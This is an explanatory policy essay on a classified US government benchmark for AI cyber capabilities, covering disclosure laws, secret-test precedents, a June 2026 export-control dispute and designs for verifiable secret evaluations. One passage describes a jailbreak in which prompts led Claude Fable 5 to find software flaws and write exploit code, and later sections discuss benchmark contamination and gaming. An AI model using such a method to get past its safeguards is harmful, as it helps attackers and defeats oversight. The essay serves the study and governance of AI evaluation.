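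Trials also take longer than the gaps between model releases. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 were released 48 days apart, while the laboratory work in the Active Site trial took eight weeks. Benchmarks are much faster to run, so they will probably remain the main source of evidence on a new model in the weeks before its release.

The public has hardly any controlled trials on cyber attacks. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model to reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Outside evidence comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which gives results from the FrontierCyber test. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had missed. Irregular again left out the technical details. In this case, the public has no uplift study and depends on a largely confidential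 benchmark for its evidence.

The public also can't learn from a company's study whether a model has reached the government's classified threshold. That threshold covers cyber capabilities, while most uplift studies are about biology, and a company can't compare its results with a number it may not know.

### Outside testers and legal duties

Outside testers have less reason than developers to play down a risk. Ho and Berg suggest that people might have more trust in evaluations by SecureBio, RAND and the British and American government institutes. But these groups published results less often than the companies did, and in two cases they didn't name the models they tested. They may also lack access to models before release.

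When outsiders do get early access, the developer often controls what the public hears. The Opus 4.5 card has a section on red-teaming with the American testing centre, which has since stopped publishing its own research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes options for such reviews, from publishing nothing to publishing detailed or continuing reports. One option is to confirm only that an independent review took place, which gives the public some assurance but doesn't let anyone judge what the reviewers found.

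Voluntary promises to publish are sometimes weak as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 43% for the transparency of its evaluation results. The developer said it aimed to share information with governments when a model reached a critical capability, but it kept discretion over what to share and didn't commit to publishing any evaluation reports.

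Legislators have started to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must cover the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an uplift study or any particular details about one.

Under SB 53, a company can redact information to protect trade secrets, its own cyber security, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. STREAM is stricter because it calls for an independent body to vouch for what a company leaves out. California accepts the company's own explanation but forbids materially false or misleading statements about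 catastrophic risk, so a company can say little about a trial as long as it doesn't misrepresent the result.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it allows redactions on similar grounds.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each of their most advanced models. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. Companies can remove anything from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

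These rules make it harder for a company to disclose nothing, but still leave it a lot of freedom over how much detail to give. In California, a company might meet its duty to report an uplift study by stating, truthfully, that a controlled trial found no significant difference. Readers would still need the number of participants and the margin of error to know whether the model had failed to help people or the trial had been too small to tell.

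## What precedent does a secret government test set?

In law, a precedent is a court decision that later courts have to follow or at least take seriously. Executive Order 14409 isn't a court decision, and the next president can revoke it. Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out in its analysis of the new order. The records lawsuit might produce a ruling with some legal weight, but only on what the government can withhold under FOIA.

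The order can still influence later practice. When a new administration arrives, the NSA may have trained staff, a stock of tasks and a routine for dealing with AI companies, and officials usually find it easier to extend an existing system than to design a new one. The law firm Ropes & Gray also expects participation to become the norm among companies, because voluntary frameworks tend to "harden into de facto standards of care" once enough of an industry joins. It writes that a company that stays out may then face informal pressure or lose some of its reputation.

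Whether the precedent matters depends on which parts of the test later governments copy. A government could keep only its test questions secret. It could also hide the threshold or the results, or let one agency both set the standard and judge models by it. Other official tests do some of these things, but rarely all of them.

### What other tests keep secret

The College Board keeps the SAT's live questions secret but publishes the exam's design. Each college, rather than the College Board, decides whom to admit and how much a score counts, so a student who thinks the exam is unfair can apply to a college that doesn't require it.

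NIST goes further, often keeping the images in its face-recognition tests secret even after a test is over. But Truong and colleagues note that any vendor can submit software, and that NIST publishes how often each product wrongly matches two people or fails to match two images of the same person. NIST has also reported how these errors vary with race, age and sex. Like the College Board, it leaves the decision to others, in this case the agencies and companies that buy the software.

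Secret questions therefore set no new precedent. A government tester has used them for years with little controversy because outsiders could see what it measured and what it found.

Bank stress tests are a closer comparison because a regulator has hidden part of its scoring to prevent gaming and has itself acted on the scores. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Suppose a bank has capital (roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses) worth 12% of its risk-weighted assets, and the Fed estimates a fall to 8% at the worst point. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, say half a point, to the four-point fall and sets the bank's buffer at 4.5%. The bank must hold this buffer on top of the general minimum, also 4.5%, for a total of 9%.

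The Fed publishes the recession scenario, the formula for the buffer and each bank's results, but for years it gave only partial descriptions of the models that turn a scenario into losses. Suppose the Fed's model predicts a 3% loss on two kinds of loan, but one of them would actually lose 6% and pays more interest to make up for it. A bank that could see the model would buy more of the riskier loans without changing its test result. If every large bank did the same, they would all lose more than the test predicted in the same recession. Fed officials also worried that banks would copy its models if it published them, and stop developing their own.

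Banks complained that the hidden models made their capital requirements hard to predict, and that the Fed was in effect setting binding rules without asking for public comment. Their trade associations sued in December 2024. Secrecy may also make banks too cautious. The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams have modelled this problem and find that a bank that can't see the regulator's model may avoid useful investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can offset this by making the test easier, but in some conditions it does better to disclose part of the model.

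In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in full and to take public comment on major changes to them. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal, partly because he expected banks to exploit what they learned. In February 2026 the Fed set that year's scenarios after public comment. It left the existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models.

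Even when the Fed's models were secret, a bank knew its result and what it had to do about it, and could ask the Fed to reconsider. Banks could also sue, because the buffer is a legal requirement. A developer in a voluntary AI review would find it much harder to argue that the government had imposed a rule without public comment. The voluntary scheme is easier on developers, but it weakens the threat of a lawsuit, which was one of the pressures that helped push the Fed to disclose its models.

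The NSA has faced a similar argument before. In the 1970s the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed by IBM, to protect unclassified data. The government published the whole method but not the design criteria for eight tables at its core, which the NSA had reviewed. The NSA had also pressed for a shorter key. Critics suspected that the agency had planted a weakness that only it could use.

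They seem to have been wrong about the tables. In 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method of attack, differential cryptanalysis, which broke several other ciphers but worked poorly on DES. Four years later Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the attack in 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept the criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

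The critics were right that the key was too short. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all, so a 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long to search. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every DES key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a key-searching machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in under three days.

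The NSA's secrecy protected something valuable for over a decade, but it also caused distrust, some of it justified. Outsiders could eventually judge both the secrecy and the distrust because they had the cipher itself and could attack it. With the classified AI benchmark, they have neither the tasks nor the reasons for choosing them. To replace DES, NIST instead held an open competition in which cryptographers from around the world published their designs and attacked one another's.

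| Case | What the holder hides | What the holder publishes | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Live questions | Design and studies of how well scores predict grades | Colleges, each by its own standard |
| NIST face-recognition tests | Test images | Protocols, measures and each product's error rates | Buyers of the software |
| Bank stress tests, early 2026 | Some details of the loss models | Scenario, buffer formula and each bank's results | The Federal Reserve |
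| DES | Design criteria, until 1994 | The complete cipher | Anyone choosing a cipher |
| Classified AI benchmark | Tasks, scoring rule, threshold and, so far, results | Subject | The NSA's director and other officials |

Many of the tests in this table keep their questions secret, as the benchmark does, but few if any hide their threshold and results. It is also unusual in this table for one agency to set the standard, apply it, and hide both the threshold and the results.

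### Favouritism, appeals and small developers

Critics of the secrecy come from several political directions. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that official evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If the public can't see the criteria or the results, it has to take the government's word as well as the company's. People may suspect cronyism when officials approve a model and hostility when officials block one, and the government can't easily refute either suspicion without showing its reasons.

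Londoño also asks whether a company would still be liable if it made a false safety claim, got the government's approval and then released a model that did damage. A car maker can't escape responsibility just by passing a crash test, but people know what the test covered. Nobody can say how much weight a court should give to passing a test whose contents are secret. He accepts that officials should classify details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

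Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". In an X post that Forlini quotes, he objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". His complaint is about the combination of secrecy and voluntary compliance. The public can at least inspect a voluntary rule if it is published, and can rely on a secret rule to have some effect if it is binding, but it can do neither when a rule is both secret and voluntary.

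Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) makes a broader legal case. It describes an executive branch that chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight. It also says the administration has used regulation to play companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI companies before. These concerns are a reason to make the rules public, but they don't show that officials have used this framework to favour anyone. Outsiders can't check for favouritism without knowing who the trusted partners are and why they were chosen.

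A developer also has no obvious way to appeal. In the invented cyber test, suppose the evaluator tells a company that its model is covered but not that the threshold is 60%. The company thinks ten of the 200 tasks accepted wrong answers, which would have raised its score by as much as five points. It can't tell whether correcting those tasks would change the outcome, so it doesn't know whether an appeal is worthwhile. Ropes & Gray adds that a company may not know before the test whether its model will be covered. That makes it hard to promise customers a release date.

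Large companies have seen the framework and know whom to ask about it, while companies that weren't invited have to guess. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares this to a race in which only some runners know the rules. According to The Next Web, a group of critics with otherwise different views wrote to the government in September asking it to share how it reviews models.

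The harm to small developers is still mostly a prediction. Most of them don't make state-of-the-art models, and the framework reportedly leaves out open ones, so many would never face a review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers think the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up. But others fear that customers will come to prefer closed models as "government-approved", and companies with open models don't know whether they could submit one voluntarily. Publishing the definition of a covered model would answer that question without revealing any of the test's tasks.

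### The case for keeping it secret

Supporters can reply that many of these objections treat the test as a licence or a safety certificate. The order forbids using its testing provisions to create a licence. Axios reports that the White House adviser David Sacks secured this limit because he feared that the biggest companies would capture a licensing system. A published pass mark with formal hearings and appeals would look much more like a licence than the current arrangement does. Companies might schedule releases around it, and customers might treat a pass as proof of safety.

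A Semafor column that both explains and criticises the secrecy suggests that the real use of the process is to give officials advance knowledge of coming capabilities, for both attack and defence. Governments keep that kind of knowledge private anyway. If the NSA learns in March that a model can break into a common type of router, it can help fix government routers before the model's public release in April. Publishing a score would add little to that work.

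This answers part of Londoño's criticism, because a private warning can work without reassuring the public. But officials also help decide which outside organisations get a model early. A hospital left off the list, or a security company whose competitor is on it, has an interest in the criteria even if nobody calls the result a certificate.

Limiting the test to cyber abilities also makes the secrecy easier to defend. The NSA knows about software flaws and foreign hacking methods that a civilian tester doesn't, and it could use that knowledge to write more realistic tasks. Those tasks would have to stay secret because publishing them could help attackers. There is also a case for hiding some results, at least for a while. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policy, warns that foreign spies could steal a powerful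 model while it is still inside the company. Announcing that an unreleased model had an exceptional score would show them which model to target. This reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the company releases the model.

Another defence, from the columnist at Semafor, is that the science is too young for there to be much to disclose. He writes that the government isn't hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, when people could fly but making flight safe would take decades of research and regulation. If officials published a threshold now, they might give a rough guess more authority than it deserves and then feel bound to defend it, whereas they could quietly correct a secret one in a week.

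This argument has some merit, because cyber tests have become outdated within months, and writing a formal rule with public comment could take longer than the test stays useful. But immature tests also tend to contain the most mistakes, which makes outside criticism more useful. The columnist himself writes that safety evaluation relies on what people have learned from past mistakes, and engineers can't learn from mistakes they never hear about. A government could publish a threshold and label it as provisional. It could also announce that it hasn't set one yet, which would give companies more information than saying nothing.

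The comparison with other products doesn't help the defence much either. Semafor's columnist concedes that the United States doesn't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how federal officials crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. A car maker that knows how the test works may build a car that is safest in that particular crash, but this is still an improvement. Publishing a working cyberattack has no similar benefit. This difference justifies keeping the tasks secret, but it's harder to see how it justifies keeping the definition secret.

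### The export controls of June 2026

The argument that the scheme is voluntary became harder to defend ten days after Trump signed the order. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with weaker safeguards, for selected security partners. On 12 June a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

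Anthropic said that night that it had been given very little evidence. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described a possible jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) only verbally. Anthropic understood that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

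An unnamed official told Axios that the Commerce Department had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official added that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. If that was the aim, evidence about the quality of Anthropic's safeguards would not have been enough on its own to decide whether the models could be released.

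Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) gives the fullest technical account. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable, rather than Mythos, to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight listed for the attack code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

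Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, and outsiders can't repeat its tests without the Amazon report. Getting past the safeguards once might also matter even if the first result is harmless, because the same method could later unlock something worse. Anthropic answers that the method was narrow and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The government hasn't published evidence to the contrary. Its letters became known mainly because journalists saw them, and Lutnick's public explanation at the end was a post on X about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

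The restriction ended in two steps, the first on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cites "significant progress" and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and the licence terms if circumstances changed. Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials had worried, separately from the jailbreak, about a Mythos partner's links to China. The partner was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

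On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that the government's testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described the centre's view correctly, the Commerce Department's technical staff thought highly of the old safeguards, which its secretary had judged inadequate. Only a published assessment could show whether the staff had reservations.

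In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic presented the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and didn't describe them as a condition for getting the models back.

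Whatever the bargain was, the company promised early access while the government was restricting its products. The promise also exceeds the order's limits, since national security covers more than cyber attacks.

This doesn't prove that the order is compulsory. The framework didn't exist in June and, as far as anyone knows, neither did the benchmark, so the government wasn't punishing Anthropic for skipping them. The Commerce Department used powers it already had and could have used without Trump's order. The government may also have been retaliating, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But the Amazon report was real, officials eased the controls within two weeks, and Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding.

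The order's text makes reviews voluntary, but a developer thinking of declining one has to consider what happened to Anthropic. According to the official's account, the government asked for a voluntary pause and imposed a licence when it didn't get the pause. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind export controls, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public comment and court review, so a company has few ways to fight a decision quickly. OpenAI wasn't under export controls, but on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. According to Axios, OpenAI called the government's reviews of the model unsustainable.

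The June case also weakens the idea that a published threshold would make the government predictable. Officials acted on a report about safeguards, while the classified benchmark measures abilities, so a company could know the threshold, keep its model below it and still receive a letter from the Commerce Department.

### Who is likely to copy it

Some supporters already want to extend the scheme. America First Policy Institute points out that AI companies use new models internally before outsiders know about them, and estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the public ones. It says the government could extend the voluntary framework to internal models, require leading companies to hand over any that reach the classified standard, or have companies report on them regularly, perhaps monthly. It also recommends similar benchmarks for biological weapons and other dangers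 once models are capable enough.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, also broadly favoured the order. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien) recommends adding chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, along with the ability to speed up AI research. But it treats the balance between secrecy and congressional oversight as unsettled, and one of the institute's researchers notes in it that the order gives independent evaluators no apparent role.

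Under the present order, a company that dislikes the hidden threshold can at least formally decline to take part. If the government instead required every company to submit any model that reached the threshold, companies would have a legal duty that depended on a number they might not know. In the invented test, a company whose model scored 59% on its own practice tasks couldn't tell whether it was obeying the law. The duty would be workable only if companies had to submit every model that might qualify, or if the government told them the threshold in confidence. If the government created a similar benchmark for biology, it would have good reason to hide the questions, but no better reason than with the cyber benchmark to hide the threshold from the companies bound by it.

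Other governments may copy the scheme. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency, and that their own governments might object. The same problem would arise if a foreign intelligence service asked Anthropic or OpenAI for a model and refused to publish its criteria, and American officials could hardly complain about a method their own government uses. Allies were already unhappy in June, when the export controls cut off their access to Mythos without warning. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

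But the habit may not last. In late September the administration tried a more open approach, at least on paper, when Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and outside audits. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord fills a single page and Trump described it as self-policing. Unlike the review framework, the accord is public. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards of internal control, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't mention publishing the auditors' findings.

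Congress could also intervene. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their links with the White House. One bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Under a law like that, the NSA could keep writing and running secret tasks while a civilian agency set the threshold in public and decided the consequences of a score.

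## How can a test stay secret and still be checked?

Truong and colleagues propose keeping an AI benchmark's content secret and publishing its design. The SAT and NIST's face-recognition tests already work roughly this way. But to judge a test whose questions they can't see, outsiders need a more detailed design than a phrase like "advanced cyber capabilities".

### What a published design has to contain

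The invented test of 200 cyber tasks would first need a statement of the ability it measures, precise enough that someone could prove it wrong. "Skill at hacking" is too vague, but a security expert can check "the ability to break into an office network of up to 50 computers with outdated software and nobody on guard" against the evidence. Readers can also see from this wording that the score doesn't cover, for example, a bank with a security team.

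The design would also include a plan of the test, showing how many tasks there are of each kind and how hard they are. It would state the scoring rule, which readers need to interpret a score, and the test conditions, including the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and whether its safeguards are on.

The most important part is evidence that scores rise with the ability being tested. If students average 15% on the tasks and professional security testers average 70%, the test at least separates beginners from experts. The evidence would be stronger if models with high scores also did well in a realistic exercise built by someone else. Truong and colleagues say outsiders also need to examine reliability and bias. An evaluator could report how much a model's score changes between two runs of the test, and whether a second set of tasks written to the same plan ranks the models in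 the same order. STREAM asks companies for some of this information about their biology tests.

Outsiders can't repeat the studies without the tasks, so they still have to trust the evaluator's figures. A public practice set gives them something to inspect. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the industry group's test of whether AI systems give harmful responses. For each language, MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts and keeps another 12,000 for the official test. It also publishes its standard for judging responses and each system's grades.

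If outsiders found that 5% of the practice prompts were badly written, they could reasonably suspect that a similar share of the hidden prompts were too. That inference is sound only if the two halves are alike, which MLCommons could show by publishing several models' scores on both. The scores might also expose a developer that had trained on the practice prompts, because its model would do unusually well on them.

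Truong and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding questions. Others would hide the grading rubrics as well, and think that repeatable results matter less than uncontaminated ones. Truong and colleagues also accept that hidden questions lose their value with repeated use, so an evaluator who adopts their plan has to keep replacing the questions or limit how often models are tested on them.

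### Keeping the questions from the developer

Evaluators could stop developers from logging their questions by running the model themselves, but they would need the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which few companies will hand over. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to keep both the questions and the weights private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, the software non-profit OpenMined and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

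The pilot used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a test in an enclave is meant to work:

1. One side rents the enclave from a cloud company and starts it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes its hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
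3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in its questions and any grading code. Both use encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret lines if the enclave confirms that those lines use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
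6. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whomever they have chosen. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Steps 2 and 3 are called remote attestation, which proves that a genuine chip is running particular software at that moment. Someone trustworthy still has to be able to read the software, because attestation doesn't prove that it is harmless. Ideally, anyone could also rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash.

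The two sides can also limit which results leave the enclave. Trask and colleagues compare the method to a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. In the same way, an enclave could compare a model's score with a secret threshold and report only whether the model reached it.

In the pilot, the enclave ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google loaded the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and its own software for running the model. AVERI loaded questions from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and AVERI's staff graded the answers. The report gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. In a separate run, the Singapore institute used its own private questions,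 written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute, had no secrets to protect because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

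The technical report is more cautious than the announcements. Google's engineers couldn't run the model using only open-source parts, so some of the code was closed to inspection and didn't go through the check on approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because the build needs private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

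Trask and colleagues write that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break into an enclave. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the result, but in this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was the party AVERI was hiding the questions from. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, which would have meant deliberately abusing its own systems. Still, the evaluators had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with someone else checking the attestation, would remove much of that dependence.

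The pilot also did not establish whether the tested model was the one customers use. Attestation covers the software, but that alone doesn't show that the weights Google loaded match those in its public product. An evaluator could test this roughly by sending the same harmless questions to both models and comparing the answers. Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, report no scores, so the pilot provides no evidence of how safe the model is.

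The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, according to Nvidia figures cited by Trask and colleagues. They found that legal agreements and reviewing each other's code took more effort. The largest models would also need many linked machines instead of one chip.

A double-blind test also has a less obvious drawback. Developers who can't see the questions or answers can't point out bad questions or errors in the answer key.

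If both sides trust the same third party, they don't need the enclave. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's new programme accepts datasets from one group and models from another. The data providers learn how leading models do on their data, and the developers learn how their models compare with others. NIST promises that nobody will train a model on the data. This arrangement is much simpler than attestation, but it depends on NIST keeping that promise and on developers being willing to submit their models.

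### Proving that nobody changed the questions

An evaluator can also use a hash to prove that it didn't alter a test after seeing the results. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Suppose a test has three multiple-choice questions with the answers a, b and c. A widely used hash function, SHA-256, turns the text "abc" into a string of 64 characters that starts with ba7816bf. The evaluator publishes that string before the test and the answers afterwards. Anyone can then put "abc" through the same function and see that the strings match. If the evaluator had changed the last answer to d, the new string would look completely different.

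In this simple version, a developer could work out the answers from the hash. Three questions with four options each have only 4³, or 64, possible answer keys, so the developer could hash them all in an instant and see which one matches. The evaluator therefore adds a long random string to the answers before hashing them, and reveals the string with the answers at the end. *LLM Olympiad* similarly proposes encrypting the file of questions and publishing the hash of the encrypted file.

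A commitment shows that the questions stayed the same, but not that they were any good. If the right answer to the third question was d, the hash of "abc" would still match, because the evaluator made the mistake before the test.

Commitments would also be useful for thresholds. In the invented test, the evaluator could publish a hash of "60%" combined with a random string before it saw any scores. If it revealed both a year later, developers could confirm that it hadn't moved the pass mark to catch or spare a particular model. A dated commitment would also show that the threshold was secret rather than undecided, because an agency that hadn't chosen one would have nothing to commit to. This would work only if the evaluator published a single hash. If it quietly committed to 50%, 60% and 70%, it could later reveal whichever suited it.

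The evaluator can also commit to each task separately. For a test of 200 tasks, it would publish 200 hashes, an auditor would pick 30 at random, and the evaluator would show the auditor only those 30 tasks. The auditor could confirm that they were the original tasks and look for mistakes, while the other 170 stayed hidden.

### Releasing or replacing the questions

Some tests need to stay secret only until models have taken them. *LLM Olympiad* proposes an exam modelled on the international school olympiads. The organisers publish the rules, scoring policy and computing limits in advance, but not the questions or the kinds of task. Outside researchers propose tasks, but can't enter a model in a round they contribute to. A committee chooses the final set and seals it. Developers then commit to one version of their model before anyone outside the committee sees a task, and the organisers run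 every model with the same software. Afterwards they publish the tasks and the scoring code.

Committing to one version also limits the trick of testing 27 versions and publishing the best score. A developer can still try many versions internally, but it has to choose one without knowing how any of them did on the secret test.

Publishing the questions afterwards lets other people find faulty ones, which can hide large differences between models. *LLM Olympiad* cites a corrected edition of GSM8K, a school maths test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a large Llama model made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected edition.

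Nobody has yet run such an exam, and *LLM Olympiad* acknowledges several difficulties. The organisers would have to be trustworthy and find people willing to write hard questions in secret. A small set of tasks might favour some models by chance. Developers who won't hand over their weights would have to offer online access instead, and the organisers couldn't tell whether the model behind it had changed or was getting hidden help. Under the proposal, the organisers would label those results as less certain. Developers could also appeal against scoring errors, which the American framework doesn't seem to allow.

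Another approach is to replace the questions so often that old ones don't matter. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, which creates a new test every six months from recent research papers. A program turns passages into questions that require the model to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose what comes next. Liang and colleagues use each test once, then publish it and mark it as expired.

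They also measure how much better a model does on older public tests than on new ones. For a single pair of tests, the measure is twice the difference between the two scores, divided by their sum. A model that gets 80% on the public test and 40% on the new one has a value of 2 × (80 − 40) / (80 + 40), or 0.67, while a model that does equally well on both has a value of 0. A high value could mean that the model had seen the public questions, but the new test could also be harder. A high value is more suspicious when other models that took the same two tests have much lower values.

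Liang and colleagues published evidence that their test is consistent. When they generated one set 32 times from the same papers, a small Llama model's scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. The evidence that the test measures something useful is weaker. Its model rankings correlated at between 0.61 and 0.76 with those of Chatbot Arena, which is itself flawed. Ordering sentences may be a reasonable test of reading, but it doesn't test whether a model could break into a network.

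Publishing test questions after the exam suits mathematics much better than biology. The owner of a maths test who publishes a used problem loses only the chance to reuse it, and readers may find an error in the solution. A question about rescuing a failed virus experiment can be just as useful to an attacker after the exam as before it. For security-sensitive tasks, *LLM Olympiad* suggests delaying publication, blacking out dangerous details or warning the affected parties first. Delay works for software flaws, which companies can fix in the meantime, but not for biology. Blacking out the details is safer but may leave readers unable to tell whether the answer was right.

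Replacing biology questions is also expensive. At the price of WMDP, a new set every six months would cost more than $400,000 a year. A program like ArxivRoll's can't easily write them, because some of the most useful questions depend on practical knowledge that specialists haven't written down. New maths problems cost money too, but their owner can at least get some return on the expense by letting the public check them.

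Later release also can't correct a decision that someone has to make before the questions come out.

### Assessors with security clearances

When the questions can never be public, the remaining option is to show them to a few trusted outsiders. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy think tank, proposed this for the NSA's benchmark. It argued that no outside expert can catch errors if the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

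The proposal would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations work for the government under long-term contracts that restrict their other work. The Federation names four with experience in AI and computer security: a centre run by MITRE, one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. None of them depends on money from the AI companies whose models it would assess.

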